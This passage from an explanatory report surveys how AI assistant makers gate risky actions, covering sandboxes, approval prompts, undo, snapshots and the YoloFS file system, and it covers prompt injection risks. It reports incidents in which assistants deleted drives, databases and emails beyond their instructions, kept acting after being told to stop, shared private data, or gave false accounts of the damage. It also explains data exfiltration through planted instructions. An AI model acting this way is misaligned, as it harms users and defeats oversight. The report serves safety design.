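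Microsoft listed among the known problems with early versions that a computer would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. A user who tried to shut down could also get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC".

The workspace complicates even a request for dark mode. Windows stores the theme separately for each account, so an assistant that clicked through the menus on its own desktop would presumably darken that desktop and not the user's. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a System Settings connector, a tool that lets assistants switch between light and dark mode or troubleshoot problems. It gives an assistant less access than control of the whole screen would, but more than the safest option, a tool that can only change the theme.

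The last layer is a digital signature. Software that connects an assistant to Windows must carry one from a trusted source, so that Microsoft can revoke the signature and block an assistant that is malicious or misbehaves. Android uses signatures similarly for some permissions. A signature identifies the maker, which deters fraud, but a signed assistant can still follow instructions that a stranger hid in a web page.

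Microsoft is vaguer about when the assistant has to ask. One goal in Microsoft's support article is for users to approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. But in describing the product, Microsoft wrote only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive or important steps. It didn't list those steps there, so readers can't tell from the description whether the assistant would ask before deleting a folder.

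### Containers and the plans for Copilot

The workspace design has since spread beyond Copilot. Microsoft Execution Containers, a set of sandboxes for assistants from any company, went from a test version in June 2026 to general release in October. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, already support them, Infobae reported, and Anthropic plans to add support for Claude Code.

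A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses the assistant may use. Windows enforces the list, and the assistant can't edit it. Exame's *A nova era do Windows* (2026) gives Microsoft's example of an assistant that updates a website. The assistant may need to change the site's code and read the server's configuration, but this doesn't justify letting it change the configuration.

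Listing files and network addresses together avoids the problem Android creates by scoring each permission separately. If an assistant may read a tax folder but connect only to its own vendor's servers, it can't post the folder's contents on a stranger's website.

How much protection a container gives depends on how the developer sets it up. In permissive mode, Windows records a forbidden access but lets it go ahead. This helps developers find out what an assistant needs, but it means a product can support the containers without blocking anything. The level of isolation also varies. The lightest version restricts a single process, which suits programmers who run code every few seconds. For riskier work, Microsoft listed small virtual machines as a planned feature, because research shows that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

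In October 2026 Microsoft announced three switches that will give Copilot wider access to Windows on Copilot+ PCs. Users can turn each one on or off separately. The first lets Copilot read files and recent activity, the second lets it act within Windows, and the third lets it use models on the computer. With the user's permission, Copilot will be able to take actions such as moving files, changing settings and writing code, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft Copilot+ PCの新機能、エージェントタスクをローカル処理* (2026).

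The first two switches separate access to data from the power to change it, so a user can let Copilot find a document without letting it rename or move anything. The third concerns privacy more than permission, since a local model can work without sending the text to a server. As of October, Microsoft had not made clear whether users could require that all processing be local.

In a Microsoft demonstration, an executive asked Copilot to answer an accountant's email requesting tax documents. Copilot worked out which documents the accountant needed, found them in three folders, renamed them, compressed them into one file and drafted a reply. This took about a minute and didn't use the cloud, Mynavi News reported. Copilot then waited for approval before sending the email.

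That is a sensible place to stop, because until then nothing had left the computer and the user could still put the files back. But the prompt comes after many steps, and the user sees only an email with one compressed attachment. If Copilot has included a spouse's medical bill by mistake, the user will notice only by opening the attachment.

### Assistants on the web

Running an assistant in a separate Windows account can protect the files on a computer, but it can't cancel a flight the assistant booked by mistake. When an assistant works on other companies' websites, any harm happens on their servers, so the vendor has to rely more on the assistant stopping at the right moment.

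Google's auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome, asks for the user's approval at two stages. Before it starts, the user sees a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the information it will submit, and taps "Start Task". Later it pauses for payments, password sign-ins and final orders, and the user can either review the step or take over, according to an undated Financial Express guide, *How to use Gemini on Android for automatically filling forms, navigating websites*. The assistant still performs a step that the user reviews, but a user who takes over can enter a password without the assistant needing to know it.

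The later pauses matter because the user approves the plan before the assistant has read any of the pages, so the plan will not show whether a page contains a prompt injection.

Financial Express reports that Gemini never completes a payment without explicit approval. Google's own description is less absolute. In Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device*, a director of the Chrome team said that auto browse asks for confirmation "before completing some sensitive tasks". She did not say which sensitive tasks it completes without asking.

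Google treats sign-in differently in Gemini Spark, its assistant for longer errands. Once the user gives permission, Spark can use saved credentials and the accounts that the user has already signed in to in Chrome. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) mentions contacting the landlords of flats that the user has bookmarked as one such errand. Spark still needs approval for sensitive actions, whereas auto browse also stops at sign-in.

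Anthropic has moved further away from asking users to approve each operation. On August 14, 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In auto mode, a second model reviews each operation in place of the user. If it blocks one, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each operation.

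Anthropic designed the review to block operations that are irreversible, destructive or "aimed outside your environment". In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The review blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request. So deleting data and changing who has access go through the same review as everything else, rather than each having a fixed rule.

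The one fixed exception is sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which the reviewing model is never supposed to approve, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

OpenAI's guidance for developers, discussed earlier, sets different rules for password changes and logins. In Codex, the rules depend on the mode the user has chosen. Anthropic commissioned a comparison that covered two of these modes, Auto-review and Full Access, as they stood in July 2026. Auto-review also relies on a second model.

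### The rules side by side

The table gives the gate for eight operations. Some Windows entries come from the 2025 tests of Copilot Actions and others from the October 2026 plans. The Claude entries date from August to October 2026. A dash means the documents and news reports named above specify no gate for that operation, though the vendor may specify one elsewhere.

| Operation | Windows | Gemini auto browse | Claude in auto mode | OpenAI |
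|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a display setting | Ask, then offer an undo where possible | Not a browser task | Run after review | — |
| Change a security setting | Ask, or hand over if the assistant can't change it | Not a browser task | Refuse if review finds it exceeds the request | Hand over the last step of a password change |
| Search files | Ask before opening personal folders, by default | Not a browser task | Run after review | — |
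| Delete files | May ask | Not a browser task | Refuse if review finds it destructive | — |
| Sign in | — | Ask or hand over | Run or refuse after review | Run, if the user's request called for it |
| Pay | Use card details only where the user has authorised it | Ask or hand over | Run or refuse after review | — |
| Send a message | Ask, in the 2026 Copilot demonstration | Ask if the form is sensitive | Refuse if it would leak code or secrets | — |
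| Run a command | Ask | Not a browser task | Run or refuse after review | Depends on the mode in Codex |

Microsoft and Google want the user to decide about payments. The vendors also agree that information leaving the user's control deserves more caution than a change on the user's own machine. Copilot stopped before sending the email but not before the renaming, Google shows in advance what auto browse will submit, and Anthropic's one fixed refusal concerns secrets. These choices fit the scores for the tax documents in the previous section.

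Vendors can divide file searches more finely than the table does. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that a search through Ask Copilot, a box on the taskbar, would return files without giving Copilot access to their contents (*Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC*, 2025). Such a search can run without asking the user for permission. A search in which the model reads the documents may need permission, even though the user might type the same words for both.

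Vendors differ most on signing in. Auto browse pauses when a site asks for a password, Spark can use a saved password with permission, and OpenAI may treat the user's original request as permission enough. They disagree because some treat logging in as harmful in itself, while others treat it as a step that makes harm possible. If an assistant must ask before every purchase and message, logging in without asking adds little risk of a wrong order, but it still lets the assistant read everything in the account.

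Products treat deletion and commands differently partly because they have different users. Programmers run commands all day, so a prompt for each one would slow them down a lot, and version control may let them easily undo a wrong deletion. This explains Claude Code fairly well, but it explains the October extension to most Claude apps less well, because many of those users have never used version control. Anthropic tested its review at some length before making it the default, but it published figures only for Claude Code.

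The reasons vendors give cover different parts of the five measures. Microsoft mostly discusses likelihood. It says that models still make things up, and that hidden instructions in a document could lead an assistant to leak data or install malware. It therefore limits the assistant's reach through the account and the workspace. None of its four principles for assistants on Windows concerns undoing what an assistant has done. A user can revoke access to a folder, but that won't restore a file the assistant has already overwritten. Microsoft's best remedy is the undo in the Settings app, where the possible harm is smallest.

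Google's assistant pauses when an action involves money or passwords, so its pauses roughly track severity and data sensitivity. It pauses in the same way for a $5 sandwich and a $5,000 holiday, and for an order the customer can cancel and one that is final. A rule based on the type of operation is easy to explain and hard for a model to reason its way around, but it causes some unnecessary interruptions.

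Anthropic's description of what auto mode blocks comes closest to the measures, since it names irreversibility, destruction and effects outside the user's environment. But a model has to judge each of these on the spot. Zhang's trained raters often disagreed about reversibility, so a check that relies on that judgement will sometimes be wrong. Microsoft's account check requires no judgement, but it can't distinguish a sensible deletion from a disastrous one in the same folder.

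### Amazon's written advice

Amazon's design guidance *User authorized actions* (2025) tells designers to match the effort of approving an operation to its possible impact. Amazon publishes the guidance as part of Cloudscape, the design system for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, and last updated it in September 2026.

For routine operations that an assistant will repeat, such as running software tests, a small dialog lets the user grant permission once, for the current chat, or always. The assistant doesn't ask again within that limit, but the conversation still shows that the tool ran.

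A single operation with real consequences gets a different dialog. Amazon's example is putting a new version of an online shop's checkout into service. The operation happens only once, so the designer leaves out the choice of duration and the user either approves or rejects it. The dialog explains that traffic will move to the new version over about ten minutes and that the user can go back to the old one for 24 hours. Salerno and colleagues wanted approval prompts to give this kind of information.

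Before an irreversible operation, such as deleting a database, the user must correctly type a confirmation phrase to enable the "Allow" button. For reformatting a drive, the phrase could be the drive's name, which might at least make the user read it.

Under Cloudscape's rules, designers should use the typed phrase when an operation names one resource and a warning that lists the resources when it affects several. They should not combine the two. Read literally, this could make deleting three databases take less effort than deleting one. Amazon's own example of deleting three databases uses both the list and "additional written consent", which seems safer.

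Much of the remaining advice is about preventing accidental approval. The dialog should not preselect the approve button for a risky operation, because a stray press of the Enter key could then approve it. If the user never answers, the assistant should cancel the request and report that nothing happened. The outcome also stays in the conversation, so the user can check later what they allowed and for how long.

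The guidelines deal much better with the risk that an assistant will change something than with the risk that it will expose private data. One sample permission dialog, for reading a list of proposed code changes, includes the reassurance that "nothing in the repository changes". Another, for reading a shop's error logs, states that reading them does not alter the service. Both statements are accurate, but error logs can contain customers' names and addresses, and neither dialog mentions where the text will go after the model reads it. A user who picked "Always allow" because of that reassurance would have agreed to every later reading of the logs, whatever they contained by then.

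Amazon's Cloudscape guidelines cover how an assistant asks for approval, so every level ends with the user saying yes or no. They have no level at which the assistant refuses outright or has the user carry out the step. Amazon wrote them for people who run cloud services and have the authority to delete a database. A designer who used them for an assistant for the general public would have to add those two levels.

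## Deleting, overwriting and reformatting

How careful an assistant needs to be when deleting data depends mostly on whether anyone can recover it. The name of the operation is a poor guide, because a user who types "delete" rarely specifies whether the file should go to the recycle bin or be permanently erased.

### What an undo requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever wants to undo the operation can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The table compares five operations on an ordinary home computer.

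| Operation | What can undo it | When that stops working | What the undo leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to dark mode | The same switch | Never | Nothing |
| Move a file to the recycle bin | The "Restore" command | When the user empties the bin, or the computer clears it to save space | Usually nothing |
| Overwrite a file | The editor's undo command, an earlier version or a backup | In stages, as the editor closes and newer backups replace older ones | A gap, if the backup is older than the latest work |
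| Reformat a drive | A backup kept elsewhere, or sometimes recovery software | For recovery software, as new data fills the drive | Often missing names and damaged files |
| Send a message | Retraction, in some apps | After a time limit | Whatever the recipient has read |

Dark mode meets all three conditions for as long as the user owns the computer. The recycle bin meets them for a while, but it generally holds only files deleted through the desktop, and assistants often delete files with typed commands, which usually bypass it.

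Overwriting a file can be worse than deleting it, even though the file is still there under its own name. Nothing goes into the bin, and the user may not open the file for a month. Overwriting also gets harder to undo over time. While the editor is still open, one keystroke may bring the text back. Once it closes, the user needs a saved version. If the backup program keeps only the latest copy, its next run replaces the good file with the damaged one.

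Files can sometimes be recovered after a drive is reformatted. A quick format replaces the drive's index of files but usually leaves their contents in place until new data overwrites them, so recovery software may be able to restore them if everyone stops using the drive immediately. If an assistant formats the wrong drive and keeps copying files to it, each new file makes recovery less likely. Many solid-state drives also clear the freed space automatically soon after formatting.

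A sent message no longer meets the third condition once somebody reads it. Retracting it removes the text from the screen and may leave a notice that a message was there.

Undoing an operation can also cause damage, because restoring an old copy of a file overwrites the current one. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An assistant edited a file, a simulated change by another person altered a different paragraph, and the software then restored the copy saved before the assistant's edit. The other person's change was lost every time. A more careful method, which merged the two sets of changes, removed the assistant's edit and kept the other person's. When both changes affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. An undo button should therefore check whether anyone has changed the file since the assistant did.

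Even closing a browser tab can be more or less reversible, depending on the browser and the type of text box. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which many sites use for formatted writing, was lost in all three.

The same researchers labelled 536 assistant tools on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". They judged that 203 of the tools change something and put 115 of those in the irreversible class. The labels are drafts and not very reliable. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the original label for only 75. Most of the other ratings moved towards "harder to undo".

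### 290 reports of damaged files

The best evidence on how often people get their files back comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 reports covering February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report faults in software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's database of security flaws (11). The reports cover 13 coding assistants. Claude Code accounts for 97 and Codex for 61, which may reflect how many people use them more than how they behave.

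The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which somebody demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. The figures on harm use only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail.

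Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%. Assistants emptied files, replaced working code with placeholders, or replaced real data with invented data. Deletion accounted for 39% and leaked secrets for the other 17%.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). This is a problem for vendors, several of whom let an assistant write freely inside the project folder and apply strict rules only outside it. They can't block all access outside the folder, because ordinary programming tasks often need files there, such as a program's settings.

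The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered. The user lost everything affected in 23% of these cases, and part of it, such as work not yet saved to version control, in 17%. Another 29% of users recovered with substantial effort and 31% recovered easily. People are more likely to complain about a file they never got back, so this does not mean that 40% of an assistant's mistakes are permanent. But a family with one copy of its photos would probably do worse than these users, who were mostly programmers.

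Asking an assistant whether an action went well is a weak check, because assistants often fail to acknowledge damage they have caused. Among the reports that described the assistant's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up recovery steps, in 11%.

Many reports have more than one cause. The software around the model contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168, and the user's approvals to 105. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it had been told to archive. In 50, it understood the task but did more than it was asked to. One assistant, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 27, the model used a tool incorrectly, and in one of these a misplaced quotation mark caused it to wipe a drive.

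The software's protections were too weak in 147 reports. In 130, its fixed rules did not suit the task, either because they allowed too much or because they blocked so much that people turned them off. One user of the coding assistant Cursor turned off delete protection to let it remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project.

In 80 reports, users had set the assistant to run everything without asking, often after too many prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command that gave the user little idea of what it would do.

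### A wiped drive and an emptied inbox

In late 2025, Tassos M., a photographer and graphic designer from Greece who knew a little web programming, asked Google's programming assistant, Antigravity, to help him build software that would sort his pictures into folders by rating. Antigravity wiped his entire D: drive and bypassed the recycle bin, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). Recovery software could not save most of the lost media files, How-To Geek reported in an article kept by the AI Incident Database. Tassos had already copied most of what he lost to another drive.

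The assistant told him that a command meant to clear the project's cache had targeted the top of the drive instead of the project folder. Its explanation is plausible, but Google confirmed only that it knew of the report and was investigating. In July 2026 another user reported losing a C: drive in a post on Google's forum titled *CRITICAL BUG*, but nobody appears to have confirmed the loss.

Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking, and he accepted part of the blame. A prompt probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Clearing a cache is one of the safest deletions, since programs rebuild their caches, and somebody who isn't a developer could easily approve a command for it without noticing that it named the wrong folder. A check that scored only the command's purpose would have missed that error too.

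In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an assistant that can manage email. After it worked well on a small practice inbox, she pointed it at her real one and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes a screenshot in which she tells the assistant to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it keeps issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

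Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The summary in her session left out the instruction to wait. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, she called it a "rookie mistake". The practice inbox was still a sensible precaution, although it was too small to trigger the fault.

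Zhong and colleagues found the same failure in 28 reports, and they note that a better model alone can't solve it, because the model no longer has the instruction. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction it did have. The remedy for both is to enforce the rule outside the conversation. A mail tool that could list emails to delete but not delete them would have kept Yue's inbox intact, whatever was in the summary. Her pleas to stop were, like her original instruction, only text for the model to read, so a stop button that cut the tool's access directly would also have worked better.

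The deleted mail may have been recoverable. One of the commands in the screenshot has a note about moving old mail to the trash, where mail services commonly keep messages for some weeks.

### Why blocking commands by name fails

An obvious way to prevent such losses is to give the software a list of forbidden commands. Five of the six major coding assistants that Zhong and colleagues examined have such a list, with between 10 and about 150 rules. The code for one of the longer lists is 5,600 lines long.

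A blocklist matches the wording of a command, but the harm depends on the command's effect. Almost any program that can write to a disk can destroy a file, so forbidding the usual way of deleting leaves many others open. Even without trying to get around the rule, a model may respond to an error message by looking for another way to finish the job, and find one the designer never thought of.

An equally serious problem is that a single command can do many different things, depending on what follows it and which folder it runs in. A harmless-looking command to build or test a project may run a script that someone else wrote, but the filter checks only the command. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter failed because it relied on the command's wording.

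The same weakness affects the standing rules that users create. In one example, Codex asked permission to change a word in a file and offered not to ask again about the editing program it was using. A user who accepted would have let Codex edit other files with that program too. A rule covering only the exact command would have been useless, because Codex was unlikely to write the same long command again.

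Filters still help prevent some simple accidents. Claude Code asks before it runs a standard deletion command on the whole disk or the user's home folder, even in a mode that lets most other commands through. A similar check on Antigravity might have saved Tassos's drive, if the command was in a form it recognised.

### Making mistakes cheaper

A designer can accept that some bad commands will run and limit the damage they can do. If the assistant can't reach anything valuable, or the user can reverse whatever it does, most operations no longer need a confirmation prompt.

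A sandbox limits what the assistant can reach. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default change files only in the folder where the assistant is working, and Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new internet address. The operating system enforces both limits, so they apply however the command is worded, as with a separate Windows account. Anthropic argues that neither limit works well without the other, partly because an assistant that can change any file may be able to alter the system and regain network access.

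Backups protect data without limiting what the assistant can do, but they help only if the assistant can't delete them too. In April 2026, the coding assistant Cursor, running a Claude model, used a single request to delete the main database and attached backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the assistant had tried to fix a mismatch between credentials by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The recent backups were in the same volume. PocketOS eventually recovered its data. An assistant could also delete a household's backup if it is kept on a permanently connected drive.

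Snapshots are copies of the working state that software takes automatically between steps. They let the assistant return to an earlier state by itself, which can improve its work as well as protect the user's. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 82 long programming assignments. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could return to an earlier point with its files and memory of the conversation restored and a note about what had gone wrong.

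In one assignment, a smaller model repaired a software library correctly but then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. Without snapshots, it tried to recreate the files and got their contents wrong. When it could restore a snapshot, it went back to the point before the mistake, kept its repairs and chose the right setting.

Zhuang and her co-authors also tried a second model that rejected operations it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4, this did markedly worse than letting the assistant carry on. The experiment measured finished work, not harm, so it does not show that such reviews fail to prevent damage. After each attempt, an automatic checker also identified the first requirement the assistant had failed, an advantage it would rarely have in ordinary use.

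A partial rewind can be worse than none. When the researchers restored the conversation but left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, probably because the files no longer matched the restored conversation. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a related problem, in which restoring files leaves the programs using them in a state that no longer matches. Complete snapshots of the machine avoid this. *Returning to Development States* (2026) concludes that they help more when a task involves databases or newly installed software, and that simpler copies or a fresh start are often enough when it consists mainly of files.

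### YoloFS

YoloFS, a Linux file system by Zhong and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It sits between the assistant and the real disk. Its name comes from "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an assistant run everything unchecked.

When the assistant changes a file, YoloFS leaves the original unchanged and writes the change to a separate copy, which the assistant sees from then on. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files the assistant has added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can then accept or discard the changes, but the assistant can't.

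YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the assistant how the command changed the files. If a test program has deleted something, the assistant can see that and go back to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned steps stay on record, so the user can examine them later and the assistant can return to them if going back was a mistake.

Reading a secret can't be undone in this way, so YoloFS controls access separately. Each folder or file has a rule, such as "allow", "read-only" or "ask". The rule applies whichever command the assistant uses, so switching commands doesn't get around it, as it can with a command filter. If nobody answers a request in time, YoloFS denies it.

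The researchers first tested 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For instance, a code-formatting tool also deleted documentation, and a script that prepared a program for release deleted its source files. Some of the scripts were easy to read, but others were compiled, so the assistant could not simply read their code.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user in the other. GitHub Copilot did the same, though it asked about a different task. Google's Gemini CLI caused damage in nine and could not run the command in the other two. Codex tried each command in its sandbox, met a restriction and asked to run it outside the sandbox. Its requests did not mention the hidden effect, so a user could easily have agreed.

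With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for anything suspicious. In one of these, it saw that a code-checking program had deleted two files, found this unusual and reversed the change. It accepted the changes in the other three tasks. In one of those, it noticed that a script had deleted a source folder after copying it elsewhere, but took this for a normal part of the process.

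YoloFS kept the original files safe in all 11, including those three, but only until the user accepted the changes. The researchers reasonably count the three as correctable by the user, but they did not test whether real users would correct them. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code. A user who would notice a deleted folder in a list of three changes might miss it in a list of 3,000.

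The second test used 112 routine tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of them and needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. Copilot needed the user 1.3 times per task and Gemini 2.2. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS has no advantage over a well-designed sandbox on these measures, though it does let the user reject the changes afterwards.

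YoloFS is unlikely to slow work down enough to matter. On a large programming job, the main delay it added was 3.5 seconds at the end, when it moved more than 100,000 files to the real disk.

### What sandboxes and snapshots can't protect

Sandboxes get in the way of legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the task. Some sandboxes blocked tests, stopped projects from building or kept programs from using the graphics processor. The assistant then typically offers to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off.

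Claude Code has such an exit too, though the user normally has to approve the second attempt, and a stricter setting removes the option. Its sandbox does not run directly on Windows. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. For a company, this could be worse than having no sandbox, because staff may take more risks when they believe one is on. Administrators can change the setting to prevent Claude Code from starting when the sandbox can't.

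A sandbox protects the rest of the disk, but not the files the assistant needs for its task, which have to be inside the sandbox. An assistant that edits a thesis, for example, must be able to write to the thesis. Staging and backups help more here because they cover the files the assistant is working on.

None of these methods can undo the leak of a secret. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with a network connection can still leak what the assistant can read. Claude Code's default settings let sandboxed commands read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials.

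Effects outside the computer are also hard to reverse. AgentRewind restores only one folder, so it can't undo a payment or an email. *Planarian* (2026) takes snapshots that include data an assistant has changed on remote services, even services with no snapshot function. That could restore a database, but not undo a message that someone has already read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that run continuously, found that rollback of any kind was the rarest capability it looked for, and that undoing effects on the outside world was rarer still.

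Neither sandboxing nor staging protects a user who asks an assistant to reformat a drive. A sandbox that allowed it would offer no protection, and one that blocked it would prevent what the user asked for. Staging of the kind YoloFS uses works on files, but formatting replaces the file system that holds them, including any staged copies on the same drive. The remaining protection is a backup on a different drive. Before formatting, an assistant can check whether such a backup exists, when it was made, and whether a few of its files open. If it finds no backup, it can offer to make one, which may take several hours on a large drive. A user who wants a laptop ready for a buyer that afternoon may well decline, and the assistant should then leave the formatting to them.

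## Searching documents and using passwords

Searching documents can do lasting harm even though it doesn't change any files. Backups and snapshots protect against unwanted changes, but they can't undo someone seeing a bank statement. A search would still pass the first of Felt's five questions, whether the user can undo the action, because there is nothing to undo. Nearly everyone Salerno and colleagues surveyed was also more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

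### How reading does harm

Reading can do harm in three ways. It can show private information to the assistant's vendor, bring in a prompt injection, or give the assistant material that it later sends to somebody else.

When the model runs on a vendor's servers, everything it reads is sent there, and the user may not know how much that is. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, was discussing the new iPhones with a co-host when Muse, Meta's assistant, suggested turning the conversation into a column. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten remembered refusing Muse access to his messages. Muse told him it had seen only notifications, but Aten found that his computer had been copying messages to Meta's servers and had reached row 187,462 of the message database. Meta says a user has to turn on two separate settings before this can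 happen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), but Aten says he didn't turn them on. If he is right, asking an assistant what it has read is no more reliable than asking it whether a deletion went well.

Withdrawing access later doesn't help much. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press, which wrote the Los Angeles Times article, that an assistant with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. OpenAI lets users stop its always-on assistants, called dots, from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but turning off sharing doesn't automatically delete what a dot has already received. An inbox also contains messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

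Sometimes the user can't tell whether information has leaked. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that a Meta employee described getting two bank balances at the end of a message about fishing weather. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances were someone else's. Meta said the model had invented many such messages. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

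A local model, like the one in Microsoft's tax document demonstration, processes files without sending them to the vendor, but it can still follow a planted instruction or attach the wrong file.

Searching documents carries a risk of prompt injection because the model reads text written by other people. A Downloads folder holds files from employers, shops and strangers, and any of them could contain a hidden instruction that the assistant reads when it opens the file. The damage comes from what the assistant does next, so a permission check that assesses only the search will miss it. A better check would become stricter once the assistant has opened a file from outside. For example, it might let the assistant visit any website before that point but require the user's approval afterwards.

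The assistant may also share information long after reading it, while trying to help. If it finds the user's income in a tax return on Monday and remembers it, it may put the figure in a rental application on Thursday. It can also send information without an email tool, because a web address can contain data. A planted instruction could tell the assistant to open a page on a stranger's site with the user's account number at the end of the address. The site's owner would then find the number in the server's records. A tool that opens web pages could be accurately labeled "read-only" and still send data this way.

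### The dangerous combination

An attacker can use an assistant to steal private data if the assistant can see that data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination "the lethal trifecta". McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, explains that the assistant follows an instruction planted in the text with the user's own privileges, and the user never sees the attack. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the assistant or no way to get the data out. A designer who approves each ability separately can therefore create this risk even when each decision is reasonable on its own.

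In October 2025 Meta turned this idea into a design rule, the Rule of Two. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have at most two of three properties within a session. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists these as processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". The third is broader than Willison's version because it also covers deleting a file or buying something. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task needs all three, the assistant should work under supervision, such as human approval.

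The table shows what each restriction leaves possible.

*Author's illustration.*

| What the designer removes | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Find the user's own notes and email them to an accountant | It picks the wrong notes or the wrong accountant |
| Private data | Read public web pages and fill in forms | It submits a form because a page told it to |
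| Changes and outside contact | Read the whole inbox and summarise it | The summary includes a fraudster's phone number, and the user calls it |

In the last row, the user does what the assistant can't. The diagram accompanying the rule labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. The rule itself is worded more carefully, as a way to avoid only the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

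The rule is also hard to apply to the assistants people most want. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads new mail from various senders, looks through the existing inbox for context and sends replies. This ordinary product has all three properties. A designer could have it write drafts for the user to send, or let it open mail only from known contacts, though a contact's account may have been hacked. The rule also covers only one session. If an assistant keeps a memory between sessions, an instruction it picked up from a web page yesterday may still be there when it opens private files today.

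Muse had all three properties when it sold Matt Robb's keyboard. It read messages from strangers, could see the pickup address in Robb's Marketplace profile, and could reply. The buyer got the address by asking Muse for it, and didn't need a hidden instruction.

Under Meta's rule, Muse should have worked under supervision. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first gave it access to the Marketplace profile, but he told the Associated Press he had assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. On another item, Muse apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum, and Meta acknowledged that error. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that the buyer drove 30 minutes and found nobody home. Robb was glad to live in a building with security.

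A flat ban on sharing the address would not work well, because a seller who offers pickup has to tell the buyer where to come. A prompt before Muse first gave the address to each new person would have taken Robb one tap per sale. Instead, he told Muse afterwards not to agree to a pickup without checking, but this instruction, like Summer Yue's instruction to wait, was only text for the model to read.

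According to TechRadar's article on Aten's messages, a security researcher found that Muse could also be manipulated into sending a user's voice recordings to a hacker's server.

### Permission to read personal files

Because the combination is so dangerous, a user might want to limit which private data an assistant can see. Microsoft's handling of this in late 2025 shows how hard it is to offer users the right choice.

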